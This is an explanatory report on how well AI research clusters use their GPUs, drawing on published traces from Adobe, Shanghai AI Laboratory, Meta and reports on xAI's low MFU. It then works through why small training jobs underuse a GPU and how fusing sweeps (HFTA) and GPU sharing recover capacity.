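Most of CloudBrain-I's users were students and researchers from universities, and every year experienced students left and beginners arrived. On SuperCloud, people who used more GPU-hours also tended to use their GPUs better. A company's full-time researchers might therefore do better than these averages, and they may also have better equipment. At least 460 of the 756 GPUs that Lei and colleagues studied lack NVLink, NVIDIA's fast direct connection between GPUs, so jobs on those GPUs had to exchange data over slower links.

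Another difference is that university researchers usually pay nothing per GPU-hour, so a forgotten session costs them nothing. The University of Virginia exempts jobs run on purchased time from its cancellation rule, presumably because the buyer pays for any waste.

Employees may not feel the cost of an idle GPU, even when their company pays for it. *NotebookOS* (Carver, Zhang et al., 2025) analyzed interactive sessions at Adobe from June to August 2021, in which users worked in notebooks, documents that divide code into cells that can be run one or more at a time. Reserved GPUs were idle more than 81% of the time, and nearly 70% of them did nothing during the entire session. Carver and colleagues estimate that the rented servers cost about $18.3 million a month, so idle GPUs would have cost Adobe almost $15 million a month.

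Ordinary pauses between tests explain only part of this. Half of the training tasks at Adobe took two minutes or less, and the median time from one submission to the next within a session was five minutes. A session that kept this pace all day would use its GPU roughly 40% of the time. Much of the idle time must have come from sessions that nobody was using, or GPUs that users had reserved but didn't need.

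Carver and colleagues built a platform, also called NotebookOS, that assigns a GPU to a session only while code is running on it. It keeps three copies of each session on different servers, so that at least one is likely to have a free GPU nearby when the user runs a cell. On a 17.5-hour sample of Adobe's workload, it saved more than 1,187 GPU-hours, equivalent to 68 GPUs for the whole period. This is difficult because a session's variables and models must be available wherever the next cell runs. *LooseLeaf* (2026), which describes a newer system of this kind, also identifies this session state as the central problem.

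Adobe's figures show that idle sessions can be as common in a company as at a university, but they cover only notebooks. The 81% figure does not apply to sweeps and ablations, which usually run as unattended batch jobs.

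## Clusters for language-model development: Shanghai AI Laboratory, Meta and xAI

At Shanghai AI Laboratory and Meta, more than 90% of jobs needed no more than one eight-GPU server, but jobs on a hundred or more GPUs took most of the GPU time. Reported utilization at the Shanghai laboratory was far higher than on the older clusters, with medians of 97% and 99%. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reportedly had an MFU of only 11% in 2026. These are the closest public cases to a leading AI company's research computing, but none includes a utilization figure for experiments alone.

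### Acme: reported utilization near 100%

Acme is Shanghai AI Laboratory's data center. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* examines two of its clusters, Seren (2,288 A100s) and Kalos (2,416), from March to August 2023. The laboratory used them to develop language models with 7 billion to 123 billion parameters. It served finished models to users from a separate cluster, so the records, unlike Alibaba's, contain no live services.

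| Cluster | Median reported utilization |
|---|---|
| Kalos, 2023 | 99% |
| Seren, 2023 | 97% |
| Microsoft's Philly, 2017 | 48% |
| Alibaba's PAI, 2020 | 4% |

Most readings at Acme were close to 0% or 100%. The laboratory's researchers attribute this to the similarity of the jobs, nearly all of which trained or ran transformers.

Median SM activity was much lower, at about 40% on both clusters.

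Idle GPUs make both medians harder to interpret. Power use suggests that about 30% of the GPUs were idle. If those had a reported utilization of 0% and the rest 100%, the average would be 70%, well below the utilization medians. The median SM activity probably understates how busy the working GPUs were. Half of all readings were above 40%, and these must all have come from the 70% of GPUs that were working, so about 71% of the working GPUs had SM activity above 40%.

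### High reported utilization with a modest MFU

During a large training job, some kernel is almost always running, even when the GPU is waiting. A communication kernel often starts before the data from other GPUs has arrived, and it counts as running until the exchange is over. Suppose that each training step on an A100 takes ten seconds, divided as follows:

- For 0.1 seconds, no kernel runs.
- For 3 seconds, only a communication kernel runs. It occupies 10 of the 108 SMs and mostly waits.
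- For 1.9 seconds, minor operations such as normalization occupy all the SMs but do almost no arithmetic that counts toward MFU.
- For 5 seconds, matrix multiplications occupy all the SMs and run at 70% of the chip's peak.

Reported utilization is 99%, SM activity is 72%, and MFU is 35%. If a quarter of the arithmetic is recomputation, MFU falls to 26%, while the other two figures stay the same.

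The Acme researchers saw similar waiting when they profiled the training of a 123-billion-parameter model on 2,048 GPUs, taking readings every millisecond. The first version of their training software divided the model's layers into four pipeline stages and split the matrices in each layer across eight GPUs, and GPUs often had to wait for each other's results. The second version instead spread the stored parameters over groups of 64 GPUs, which shortened the waits and made training about 16% faster. Because it also used recomputation, which inflates SM activity, the speedup is a better measure of the improvement than the change in SM activity.

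The paper doesn't report an MFU for either cluster, but SM activity sets an upper limit. A GPU with 40% SM activity can't have an MFU above 40%, and in practice its MFU would be well below that.

### Evaluation jobs: numerous, slow to start and often idle

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns from a very large collection of text. It took most of the GPU time on both Acme clusters.

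| Cluster and type of job | Share of GPU jobs | Share of GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| Kalos: pretraining | 3.2% | 94.0% |
| Kalos: evaluation | 92.9% | 0.8% |
| Kalos: all others, including debugging | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| Seren: pretraining | 0.9% | 69.5% |
| Seren: all others | 99.1% | 30.5% |

On Kalos, the average pretraining job used about 3,400 times as much GPU time as the average evaluation job. Debugging took at most 5.2% of the cluster's GPU time. Debugging jobs varied widely in size because developers had to test code for jobs of every size.

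Some of the pretraining time was probably exploratory. The researchers sorted jobs by division and by details such as the job's name, so a trial run of a new model design could count as pretraining. The 94% is therefore an upper limit on the share of flagship runs. Fewer than 5% of jobs lasted more than a day, but the researchers attribute the short pretraining jobs mainly to frequent failures, which split one long run into many jobs.

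Evaluation at Acme meant testing partly trained models. Each time a run saved a copy of its model, the laboratory tested the copy on about 60 sets of questions so that developers could adjust the training. The researchers profiled one such job, which tested a 7-billion-parameter model on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Their percentages imply that it took about 221 seconds:

1. For about 65 seconds, the job loaded the model and prepared the questions.
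2. For about 114 seconds, the GPU generated answers.
3. For the last 42 seconds, CPUs ran the generated programs to check whether they worked. The GPU stayed idle but still belonged to the job.

Other evaluations left the GPU idle for longer. When the laboratory used OpenAI's GPT-4 to grade conversations, the grading could take 30 minutes.

Loading also slowed down when several evaluation jobs started on one server, because they shared a 25-gigabit-per-second storage link. A 7-billion-parameter model in a 16-bit format takes up 14 gigabytes, so one copy takes at least 4.5 seconds to load. If eight jobs each load their own copy, they need at least 36 seconds.

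Evaluation jobs were the smallest at Acme, usually needing fewer than four GPUs, but they waited the longest to start. At Philly and Princeton, jobs needing more GPUs tended to wait longer. Acme reserved most of its GPUs for pretraining, while evaluation jobs arrived in large batches at low priority and shared the rest.

The researchers built a program called a trial coordinator to speed up evaluation:

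1. It loads the model onto each server once and keeps it in main memory, where all the evaluation jobs on that server can reach it quickly.
2. When the GPU has finished generating answers, the coordinator saves them to a file and releases the GPU. A separate CPU job does the scoring.
3. It uses the known running time of each set of questions to divide the work evenly, combining short sets and splitting long ones. Sets with slow scoring go first, so that CPUs can score them while the GPUs work on the rest.

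In a test with 63 sets of questions and a 7-billion-parameter model, the coordinator finished 1.3 times as fast on one server and 1.8 times as fast on four.

This hardly increases the cluster's capacity. If every evaluation job on Kalos left its GPU idle half the time, removing all of it would free about 0.4% of the cluster's GPU time. The main benefit is that developers learn sooner whether a large run is going wrong.

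Coding mistakes also wasted little GPU time. In the laboratory's failure records, errors in users' scripts, such as missing files or wrong data types, caused 73% of failures but only 3% of the GPU time lost to failures. Hardware and network problems caused 11% of failures and 82% of the lost time. The records leave out Seren's smaller jobs, but including them would probably raise coding mistakes' share of failures without raising their share of lost GPU time.

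The Acme researchers suggest that GPU sharing may not suit language-model development, because GPU utilization and memory use were both high. On Kalos, half of the GPUs had more than 60 of their 80 gigabytes of memory in use. This is a good argument against sharing GPUs in pretraining, but it is weak evidence about small experiments. Those experiments took so little of the GPU time on Kalos that median memory use would have been almost the same if their GPUs had been idle.

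### Meta: 24,000 GPUs for research

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes eleven months of operation on two Meta clusters. RSC-1 had 16,000 A100s for many kinds of research, including language models. RSC-2 had 8,000 and served mainly computer vision. Meta trained Llama 3 on other clusters, so records from these two are better evidence about research than records that include Meta's flagship runs from that period.

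The clusters ran 4 million jobs.

| | RSC-1 | RSC-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs submitted per day | 7,200 | 4,400 |
| "Cluster utilization" | 83% | 85% |
| Share of GPU time in jobs on 256 or more GPUs | over 66% | over 52% |

Kokolis and colleagues don't define cluster utilization, but they probably mean the allocation rate. The two clusters had about 193 million GPU-hours available in eleven months, and 83–85% of that would be 160–164 million, which fits the paper's total of "over 150 million".

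More than 40% of jobs used a single GPU, often for development or evaluation. Jobs that fit on one server made up over 90% of all jobs but used less than 10% of GPU time. This leaves roughly a quarter of GPU time on RSC-1, and nearly 40% on RSC-2, for jobs that needed more than one server but fewer than 256 GPUs.

These figures don't separate exploratory work from the training of finished models. Meta trained early Llama models on these clusters, so a job on 1,000 GPUs could be either a scaling experiment or part of training one of those models. But since the clusters were built for research, many of the jobs on hundreds of GPUs were probably experiments.

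### What failures and preemption cost at Meta

On RSC-1, 60% of jobs finished normally, 24% ended with an error, and the scheduler preempted 10%. Hardware failures affected only 0.2% of jobs, but those jobs accounted for 18.7% of GPU time. Most of that time was not lost, since a job that saves its progress can resume from its last save.

Large jobs failed much more often than small ones. RSC-1 had 6.5 failures per thousand server-days. A job on 4,096 GPUs uses 512 servers, so at that rate it would fail about every 7.2 hours. Eight-GPU jobs ran for an average of 47.7 days between failures.

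Kokolis and colleagues measure the effect with the effective training time ratio (ETTR), a version of a single run's goodput that also counts time spent in the queue. For a high-priority job that hardly has to queue, it is approximately

ETTR = (1 − (restart time + half the saving interval) ÷ time between failures) ÷ (1 + time per save ÷ saving interval)

Saving more often reduces the work lost in a failure but takes more time. The best interval is about √(2 × time per save × time between failures). If saving and restarting take five minutes each, the 4,096-GPU job should save every 66 minutes:

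- Best interval: √(2 × 5 × 433) = 66 minutes
- ETTR: (1 − 38 ÷ 433) ÷ (1 + 5 ÷ 66) = 0.85

The same calculation gives 0.89 for a job on 2,048 GPUs. Kokolis and colleagues estimated an average of about 0.9 from records of real jobs of these sizes, using the same assumptions about saving and restarting.

For most experiments, preemption is a greater risk than hardware failure. Meta usually gives large jobs high priority and small jobs low priority, and the scheduler can stop any job after its first two hours. A large job that fails and restarts may displace hundreds of smaller ones. One 1,024-GPU job failed and restarted 35 times, causing 548 preemptions.

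Kokolis and colleagues estimate that such knock-on preemptions accounted for 16% of the GPU time lost through hardware failures on RSC-1. They assumed that every job saved its progress hourly and so lost half an hour of work on average when stopped. Hourly saving is typical for Meta's larger jobs, but the assumption may be too optimistic for small experiments. A job that never saves and is stopped after three hours loses all three, six times the assumed amount.

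The paper names preemption, fragmentation and failures as the main causes of lost productive work on these clusters. It deliberately leaves out MFU, which is difficult to apply to every job on a cluster. A job with an MFU of 10% would therefore count as fully productive as long as it kept making progress. The paper can't show whether most of the unused capacity on Meta's clusters was inside running jobs, as it was at Princeton.

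### xAI: what the 11% covers

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026. That spring, Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO* described an internal memo by Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX executive who had become xAI's president. Nicolls called the training performance of xAI's computers "embarrassingly low" and said the company planned to improve it significantly within two months.

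The Information, a technology news site, reported that xAI's MFU had been about 11% in recent weeks, according to a person who had seen the data in an internal memo. It also reported that xAI had around 500,000 NVIDIA GPUs, but the 11% figure may not cover all of them.

The 11% was most likely the average MFU of xAI's training jobs, since Nicolls was writing about training performance and MFU normally covers only GPUs that are training. xAI may instead have divided the arithmetic done in training by the peak throughput of its whole fleet, including GPUs that were idle or serving users. In that case, if 60% of the fleet had been training, for example, the training jobs would have had an MFU of about 18%.

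The choice of peak adds more uncertainty, partly because xAI used different kinds of GPUs. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, counted roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s and about 30,000 newer GB200s at Colossus 1, xAI's first large data center. If xAI measured its MFU against the chips' FP8 peak, the same jobs would have had an MFU of about 22% against the BF16 peak that most developers use.

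In either case, 11% does not mean that 89% of the GPUs were switched off. Mujtaba makes this mistake in *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* by comparing the figure to using about 60,000 of 550,000 GPUs. That comparison holds only if the 60,000 run at their theoretical peak, which no training job does. At a good MFU of 40%, about 137,500 GPUs would do the work of 500,000 at 11%.

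Mujtaba also gives utilization rates of 43% for Meta and 46% for Google, without naming a source. These figures are almost certainly for single runs, not fleet averages, because they match the published MFU of Llama 3's best stage and of Google's PaLM.

A researcher at a rival company, quoted by The Information, called 11% appallingly low but also said that most of xAI's competitors found it difficult to exceed 40%. The training MFU of about 20% in NVIDIA's review of its own clusters is a fairer comparison because it is an average over many jobs. If the 11% is also an average over training jobs, the fairer estimate is that xAI got a little over half as much from its GPUs as NVIDIA did, rather than a quarter as much as Meta or Google.

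### Why xAI's figure might be so low

The Information's explanation is that researchers work in bursts. They run many experiments at once, then use fewer GPUs while they study the results and decide what to do next. This would lower an average over the whole fleet, but not the MFU of training jobs, which excludes GPUs without a job. Bursts can therefore explain the 11% only if xAI counted idle GPUs.

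Immature software could lower MFU under either reading. Mujtaba blames xAI's training software and network for making GPUs wait, but offers no measurements. *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* (2026), a short summary that credits The Information, mentions delays when tens of thousands of GPUs synchronize their results. Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026) provides some support for network trouble, citing a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had problems with delays and mismatched chips when connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centers. Those problems would affect jobs spread over several sites, but not experiments that fit in one.

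According to the same short summary, some teams reran finished tests to make their GPUs look busy. The evidence is weak, but utilization targets do have this flaw, because a repeated test raises reported utilization as much as a new one does. It can raise MFU too.

Reinforcement learning is another possible cause. In this kind of training, a language model generates answers to problems, a program or another model scores them, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more likely. Generating the answers can take most of the time and uses little of a GPU's arithmetic capacity.

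A model generates text one token at a time, and for each token the GPU has to read all of the model's parameters from memory. An 8-billion-parameter model in a 16-bit format takes up 16 gigabytes. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second, so it needs about 4.8 milliseconds to read the model once. If the GPU generates 64 answers at once, it can use each parameter it reads for all 64. The arithmetic for those 64 tokens would take only about 1.0 millisecond at peak speed, so the GPU can reach at most 22% of its peak arithmetic speed.

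Utilization then falls as answers finish, because some are much longer than others. When only 16 of the 64 are still incomplete, utilization is limited to about 5%. The GPU would need to generate almost 300 answers at once before arithmetic became the bottleneck. Larger batches raise utilization, but each answer also takes up memory, and reading that memory adds further delay.

The effect on the MFU of a whole reinforcement-learning job depends on which stages the formula counts. Suppose generation takes 70% of the time at 10% of peak and training takes 30% at 35% of peak. MFU is 17.5% if the formula counts the arithmetic in both stages, but 10.5% if it counts only training. A company could therefore have an MFU of around 11% in reinforcement learning even if its training software were quite good. The news reports don't establish how much of xAI's computing went to reinforcement learning,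 so it's unclear whether this explains the company's figure.

The 11% figure is also out of date. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) reported in September that the fleet was heading for 1.44 million GPUs, almost three times its size in the spring. Mujtaba gives xAI's utilization target as 50%, which would be higher than Meta achieved in any stage of training Llama 3.

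SpaceX now has a stronger reason to reduce waste, because it can rent out GPUs its own researchers don't use. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1, according to Constantin. In November, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that Musk had told SpaceX engineers they could be fired for wasting GPUs.

### Small jobs and large experiments

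Improving the utilization of small jobs would recover much less computation at these organizations than on the older clusters. Single-GPU jobs took over 68% of GPU time at PAI but less than 2% on the two Acme clusters. If, on a cluster like RSC-1, single-server jobs took 10% of GPU time at an MFU of 10% and larger jobs took 90% at 30%, tripling the MFU of the small jobs would yield only about 7% more useful computation. Raising the MFU of the larger jobs from 30% to 35% would yield 16% more.

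But an experiment can take hundreds of GPUs if it tests how a model design behaves at greater scale or tries a new reinforcement-learning method on a large model. At Meta, such experiments could account for a large share of the GPU time used by multi-server jobs. Their efficiency matters far more than that of notebooks or single-GPU tests, but no public data measures it separately.

Large experiments probably use GPUs well when they can run on software that engineers have already tuned for a flagship run, but they may use them much less well when they test something new. On Seren, the Acme researchers trained a mixture-of-experts model on 1,024 GPUs, and SM activity was much lower than with their 123-billion-parameter dense model. The new design needed frequent communication between servers, but each of Seren's servers had only one network card. The laboratory had also not yet adapted its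 training software to mixture-of-experts models.

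## Why a small experiment cannot fill a large GPU, and what running several together gains

A small model can leave most of a GPU idle even if its code has no mistakes and it never waits for training data. Memory may deliver numbers too slowly, the matrices may be too small to occupy all the SMs, and the CPU may need longer to launch a kernel than the GPU needs to run it. Better software can remove much of the launch overhead. Training several models on one GPU can also use some of the capacity that a single small model can't.

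The calculations below are for NVIDIA's H100, which has 132 SMs, a 16-bit peak of 989 TFLOP/s, and memory that delivers 3.35 terabytes per second.

### Arithmetic per byte

Multiplying two n × n matrices gives n² results, and each takes n multiplications and about n additions, so the product needs 2n³ operations. The GPU also has to read both matrices from memory and write the result. That is 3n² numbers, or 6n² bytes in a 16-bit format. The arithmetic intensity, or number of operations per byte moved, is therefore

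2n³ ÷ 6n² = n ÷ 3

An H100 can do 989 ÷ 3.35 = 295 operations in the time it takes to move one byte. Arithmetic limits speed only when n ÷ 3 exceeds 295, or n is at least about 890. Below that size, memory bandwidth limits speed, and at n = 512 the tensor cores can reach at most 58% of their peak. Engineers call this comparison the roofline model because a graph of attainable speed rises with intensity and then goes flat at the chip's peak.

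NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* describes the comparison as a simplified rule of thumb. For example, it ignores the chip's own cache, which may still hold a small matrix that the previous kernel just wrote. When it does, the true threshold can be lower than 890.

A large matrix doesn't guarantee high intensity either. In one of the guide's examples, multiplying an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix by one only 128 wide has an intensity of 124, well below the H100's 295. This is roughly what happens when a wide model processes only 128 tokens at a time.

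Operations other than matrix multiplication usually have far lower intensity. Adding two matrices takes one operation for every six bytes moved, so memory bandwidth limits its speed at any size.

The threshold is higher on newer chips. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a 16-bit peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s for its B300s, and *TileBench* (2026) measured a memory speed of 6.54 terabytes per second on a B200, from the same generation. These figures imply 344 operations per byte, or an n of about 1,030.

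### Tiles and waves

A GPU divides the result of a matrix multiplication into tiles and gives each tile to one SM. NVIDIA lists 256 × 128 tiles as the most efficient. A 4,096 × 4,096 result contains 512 tiles of that size, almost four for each of the H100's 132 SMs. A 1,024 × 1,024 result contains only 32, which leaves 100 SMs idle.

The software can use smaller tiles to occupy more SMs, but each SM then reuses less of the data it reads and works less efficiently. The software can also split one tile's calculation among several SMs, which adds a step to combine their results.

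SMs also sit idle when the tiles don't divide evenly among them. In NVIDIA's example for the A100, which has 108 SMs, a 2,304 × 1,536 result divides into exactly 108 tiles, which the chip finishes in one wave. Widening the result to 1,544, an increase of half a percent, makes 117 tiles. The last nine need a second wave, during which 99 SMs are idle, and the multiplication takes about twice as long. In a product large enough for 20 full waves, a nearly empty last wave would add only about 5% to the time.

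### Launch overhead

The CPU can prepare kernels in advance and queue them for the GPU. If each kernel runs for longer than the CPU takes to prepare the next one, launching them adds no delay. If the kernels are shorter, the queue empties and the GPU sits idle.

In *TaxBreak* (2026), Vellaisamy, Tripathi and colleagues measured about 4.7 microseconds on an H100 between the launch command and the start of an empty kernel. *Characterizing and Optimizing LLM Inference Workloads on CPU-GPU Coupled Architectures* (2025) reports 2.4 microseconds on a different H100 machine. At peak speed, an H100 would multiply two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices in 2.2 microseconds, so the launch would take at least as long as the multiplication.

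PyTorch, the software most researchers use, adds to this because it has to interpret each operation and choose a kernel for it. Vellaisamy and colleagues ran GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model, on an H200. One pass through the model required about 380 kernels, and the CPU spent about 13.7 microseconds on each.

| Sequences of 512 tokens | CPU time for launching | GPU time for computing |
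|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 ms | 1.7 ms |
| 16 | 5.5 ms | 15.4 ms |

With one sequence, the GPU was busy for only about a third as long as the CPU spent launching kernels. The two times became equal somewhere between four and eight sequences. Extra CPU cores don't help, because a single thread launches all the kernels. A faster core does help, and overhead was 10–29% lower on the machine with the faster CPU.

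The problem is worse for small mixture-of-experts models. OLMoE, which uses about a billion of its seven billion parameters per token, launched 13,741 kernels to process 512 tokens. A dense model with a similar number of active parameters launched 850 and finished almost 12 times as fast.

### One training step of a small transformer

Suppose a researcher uses one H100 to train a transformer with eight layers and a width of 512. Each step processes eight sequences of 256 tokens, or 2,048 tokens in total. The layers have 25.2 million parameters. For simplicity, this calculation leaves out the vocabulary and the small amount of arithmetic in attention.

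1. **Useful arithmetic.** The step needs 6 × 25.2 million × 2,048 = 3.1 × 10¹¹ operations, which would take 0.31 milliseconds at peak speed.
2. **Tiles.** Most of the matrix multiplications make 64 or fewer tiles of 128 × 128, so they occupy less than half of the 132 SMs. Together the multiplications take about 0.63 milliseconds, twice the ideal time.
3. **Memory.** The matrix multiplications have intensities of 228 to 341, close to the threshold of 295, so memory hardly slows them further. But normalization, activation functions, additions and the parameter update move about 1.8 gigabytes while doing almost no useful arithmetic. This takes another 0.54 milliseconds.
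4. **Launches.** GPT-2 used about 32 kernels per layer. If the backward pass, which works out the corrections to the model, needs twice as many as the forward pass, the step has about 760 kernels. At 13.7 microseconds each, launching them takes 10.4 milliseconds.

| What the calculation includes | Time per step | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| Useful arithmetic at peak speed | 0.31 ms | 100% |
| Partly empty SMs | 0.63 ms | 50% |
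| Operations limited by memory | 1.17 ms | 27% |
| Launch overhead | 10.4 ms | 3% |

The GPU computes for 1.17 of the 10.4 milliseconds, so its reported utilization would be about 11%. These figures are rough, partly because the launch time comes from running a model rather than training one, and 760 separate kernels would probably move more than 1.8 gigabytes. But launching takes so much longer than everything else that moderate errors wouldn't change which limit matters most.

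### CUDA graphs, compilation and larger batches

A CUDA graph records the sequence of kernels once and then lets the CPU launch all of them with a single command. If this removed the launch overhead entirely, MFU in the example would rise from 3% to 27%. However, a graph usually requires the same matrix sizes, memory locations and sequence of operations every time. *Chopper* (2025) found that most launch overhead in the language-model training it examined fell between training steps, whereas graphs are usually used to reduce overhead within a step.

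Compilation turns the researcher's Python code into a more efficient program before training starts. It can merge several small kernels into one, which saves launches and avoids writing intermediate results to memory. PyTorch's compiler may go back to launching kernels individually when the code's behavior depends on the data. Compiling also takes time, which a long run soon makes up but a one-minute test may not.

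The benefit of merging depends on what was slowing the model down. Vellaisamy and colleagues tested FlashAttention-2, which does the whole attention calculation in one kernel, on a one-billion-parameter model. With one sequence of 512 tokens, it cut both kernel launches and running time by 7%. With eight sequences of 2,048 tokens, it cut running time by 69%, mainly because the GPU moved much less data.

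Increasing the batch size gives every kernel more work without adding launches. With eight times as many tokens, the example would need 2.5 milliseconds of useful arithmetic per step, while launching the kernels would still take 10.4 milliseconds. MFU could therefore reach 24% without changing the software. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) reports that increasing the batch size from 1 to 128 multiplied training MFU by 36 to 72 on six kinds of GPU, while power use at most doubled.

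But changing the batch size changes the experiment. A model that trains on the same amount of data in larger batches gets fewer updates, and the best learning rate may change too. *Horizontally Fused Training Array* adds that large batches can make some image generators unstable and produce models that do less well on new data. Sometimes a smaller batch is better. Garry's List's *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab* describes a program in which an AI agent edited a small model's training code and kept the changes that helped. One of these halved the batch from 524,000 tokens to 262,000, which allowed more updates.

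There is one case in which a researcher can give the GPU more work at once without changing the experiment. Training programs often split a batch into micro-batches and update the model only after processing them all. If memory allows, using fewer and larger micro-batches gives the same update up to rounding in most models. (Unsuitable batch sizes were among the faults that Microsoft found in underused jobs, which the next section covers.)

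### Small models with high MFU

Many models that are small by current standards are large enough to use a GPU well. *Neurograf v1* (Rotaru, 2026) trained five Romanian language models on four H100s, using the same data and nearly the same code.

| Parameters | Layers | Width | Tokens per second | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 6 | 768 | 664,254 | 12.4% |
| 560 million | 12 | 1,536 | 589,428 | 48.1% |
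| 1.5 billion | 18 | 2,304 | 223,829 | 51.0% |
| 3.2 billion | 24 | 3,072 | 104,801 | 51.9% |
| 6 billion | 30 | 3,840 | 45,231 | 41.8% |

The three models in the middle exceeded the 38–43% MFU of Llama 3's flagship run. They avoided most of the communication that a run on 16,384 GPUs needs. The code was a lightly modified version of nanochat, a compact public program, so this efficiency didn't require a team of performance engineers.

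Rotaru attributes the smallest model's 12.4% to fixed overheads such as kernel launches, synchronization and moving data. The token rates suggest that launches were not the main problem. The six-layer model should need about half as many launches per token as the 12-layer one, if both used micro-batches of the same size. If launches had been the limit, it should have processed at least 1.1 million tokens per second, but it processed 664,000. Work that grows with the number of tokens, such as preparing text on the CPUs, would explain these rates better. In that case, much of the 160-million-parameter model's low MFU was avoidable.

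Models of similar size can also have a much lower MFU than Rotaru's. *Mecellem Models* (2026) reports a median MFU of 20–21% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on Turkish legal text, also on H100s. A 4-billion-parameter model in the same project had a median of 18.7% on 400 GPUs. Both had larger matrices than Rotaru's 560-million-parameter model, so model size can't explain their lower MFU. Part of the reason may be that spreading a small model over many GPUs leaves each one with less work between exchanges of data.

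Even a very small model can be trained much faster if enough people work on it. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, studied a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed level of accuracy. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 successive records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Some of the gain came from methods that make the model learn more from each token, such as a new optimizer, so the 31-fold speedup does not mean that MFU rose 31-fold. The contest also took far more effort than anyone would spend on code for a single experiment.

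How much utilization a single run loses by being small depends mainly on the model's width and the number of tokens it processes at once. At a width of 1,536 or more, a run can reach an MFU of about 50%. In the worked example, where the width is 512, MFU would be 27% even if software removed all launch overhead. To use more of the GPU, the researcher would have to merge more kernels, change the batch, or run another job alongside the first.

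### Near-identical jobs at the Vector Institute

Sweeps provide plenty of other jobs to run. *Horizontally Fused Training Array* analyzed 51,338 jobs run in July and August 2020 at the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research institute. The jobs used 471,768 GPU-hours.

| Type of job | Share of GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Repetitive single-GPU training | 46.2% |
| Other single-GPU training | about 4% |
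| Training on several GPUs | 24.0% |
| Other or unidentified | 26.3% |

The researchers counted single-GPU jobs as repetitive if the same user submitted them within 60 seconds of each other under nearly identical names, which usually differed only in a detail such as the learning rate. These jobs took 218,000 GPU-hours, but the paper doesn't report how many of the 51,338 jobs were repetitive.

The researchers couldn't inspect the code, so they interviewed 11 of the most active users. Seven said more than half of their jobs were of this kind, and four of the seven put the share above 95%. The method could also miss sweeps submitted over several minutes.

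There is less evidence on how well these jobs used their GPUs. The cluster didn't record SM activity, so the researchers measured it for a random sample of 13 repetitive jobs. The highest figure was 24%. Most of the GPUs were T4s, which have only 40 SMs, so the same jobs would probably have used an even smaller share of an A100 or H100.

The Vector Institute served 501 academic researchers, who worked on many kinds of models. Sweeps of single-GPU jobs would matter much less at a language-model laboratory like Shanghai's, where single-GPU jobs took less than 2% of GPU time in total.

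### Fusing several models into one

The jobs in a sweep usually perform the same operations on matrices of the same size, but with different values. *Horizontally Fused Training Array* presents HFTA, software that combines matching operations from several models into one kernel.

For a layer that multiplies an input X by a parameter matrix W, the separate jobs calculate X₁W₁, X₂W₂ and so on. HFTA stacks the inputs and the parameters and uses batched matrix multiplication, a standard operation that calculates all the products in one launch. Each input is multiplied only by its own model's parameters, so the models remain independent. Convolutions, the main operation in many image models, have a similar grouped version. Most of the kernels HFTA needs therefore already exist and run efficiently.

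Two other parts of the training program have to change:

- Each model needs its own learning rate, so HFTA replaces the single number with a list.
- If the program averages the errors of B models, each model receives a correction B times too small. HFTA multiplies the average by B to restore the original size.

Fused training is mathematically the same as training the models separately, apart from rounding. In a test with ResNet-18 at three learning rates, the error curves from fused and separate training overlapped completely.

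Suppose the researcher in the worked example fuses sixteen copies of the transformer to test sixteen learning rates. A matrix multiplication that produced 64 tiles now produces 1,024, enough for almost eight full waves on an H100. If the matrix multiplications run at peak speed, each step would take the GPU about 13.7 milliseconds for all sixteen models, longer than the 10.4 milliseconds spent on launching. Sixteen separate steps would take 167 milliseconds of GPU time. Fusion would do the same work in a twelfth of the GPU-hours, at an MFU of about 37%. A two-hour sweep on sixteen GPUs would become a job of about 2.6 hours on one.

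Measured gains were mostly smaller. The table gives the best training speed on one A100 relative to training a single model on it. PointNet recognizes three-dimensional shapes, and DCGAN generates images. The next subsection explains the other three methods.

| Model | Time-slicing | MPS | MIG | HFTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet, classifying shapes | 0.9× | 2.4× | 2.4× | 11.5× |
| PointNet, labeling parts of shapes | 0.9× | 3.2× | 3.1× | 9.5× |
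| DCGAN | 3.4× | 3.3× | 3.3× | 4.4× |

The researchers chose PointNet and DCGAN because performance engineers had paid them little attention. With four more conventional models on an older V100, including ResNet-18 and a small BERT, HFTA was 2.4 to 3.9 times as fast as separate training and 1.25 to 2.2 times as fast as MPS. The speedup also depends on the GPU. For shape classification, it was 5.0 times on a V100 and 11.5 times on the A100, because one small model leaves more of the faster chip idle.

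HFTA also saves memory. Each separate training process on the V100 reserved 1.5 to 2.1 gigabytes before storing anything for its own model, so seven processes could use up almost all of a 16-gigabyte card. A fused job reserves this memory only once.

Models can be fused completely only if they match. Their learning rates and other optimizer settings can differ, but a different batch size or model design changes the matrices. When a sweep varies either of these, HFTA divides it into groups of matching models and fuses each group separately. It can also fuse only the matching layers of different designs, for a smaller gain.

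The gain also depends on the search method. Hyperband benefited less than random search because it drops candidates as it runs and eventually has too few left to fill a GPU. Across four complete sweeps, HFTA cut GPU-hours by a factor of up to 5.1.

### Time-slicing, MPS and MIG

Jobs with different code can share a GPU without fusion, as they did at Alibaba in 2020. NVIDIA's chips offer three main methods:

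- **Time-slicing** lets processes take turns. It is the default when several processes use one GPU. While one process waits for its CPU, another can compute, but kernels from different processes never run at the same moment. A kernel that occupies ten SMs still keeps other processes off the rest.
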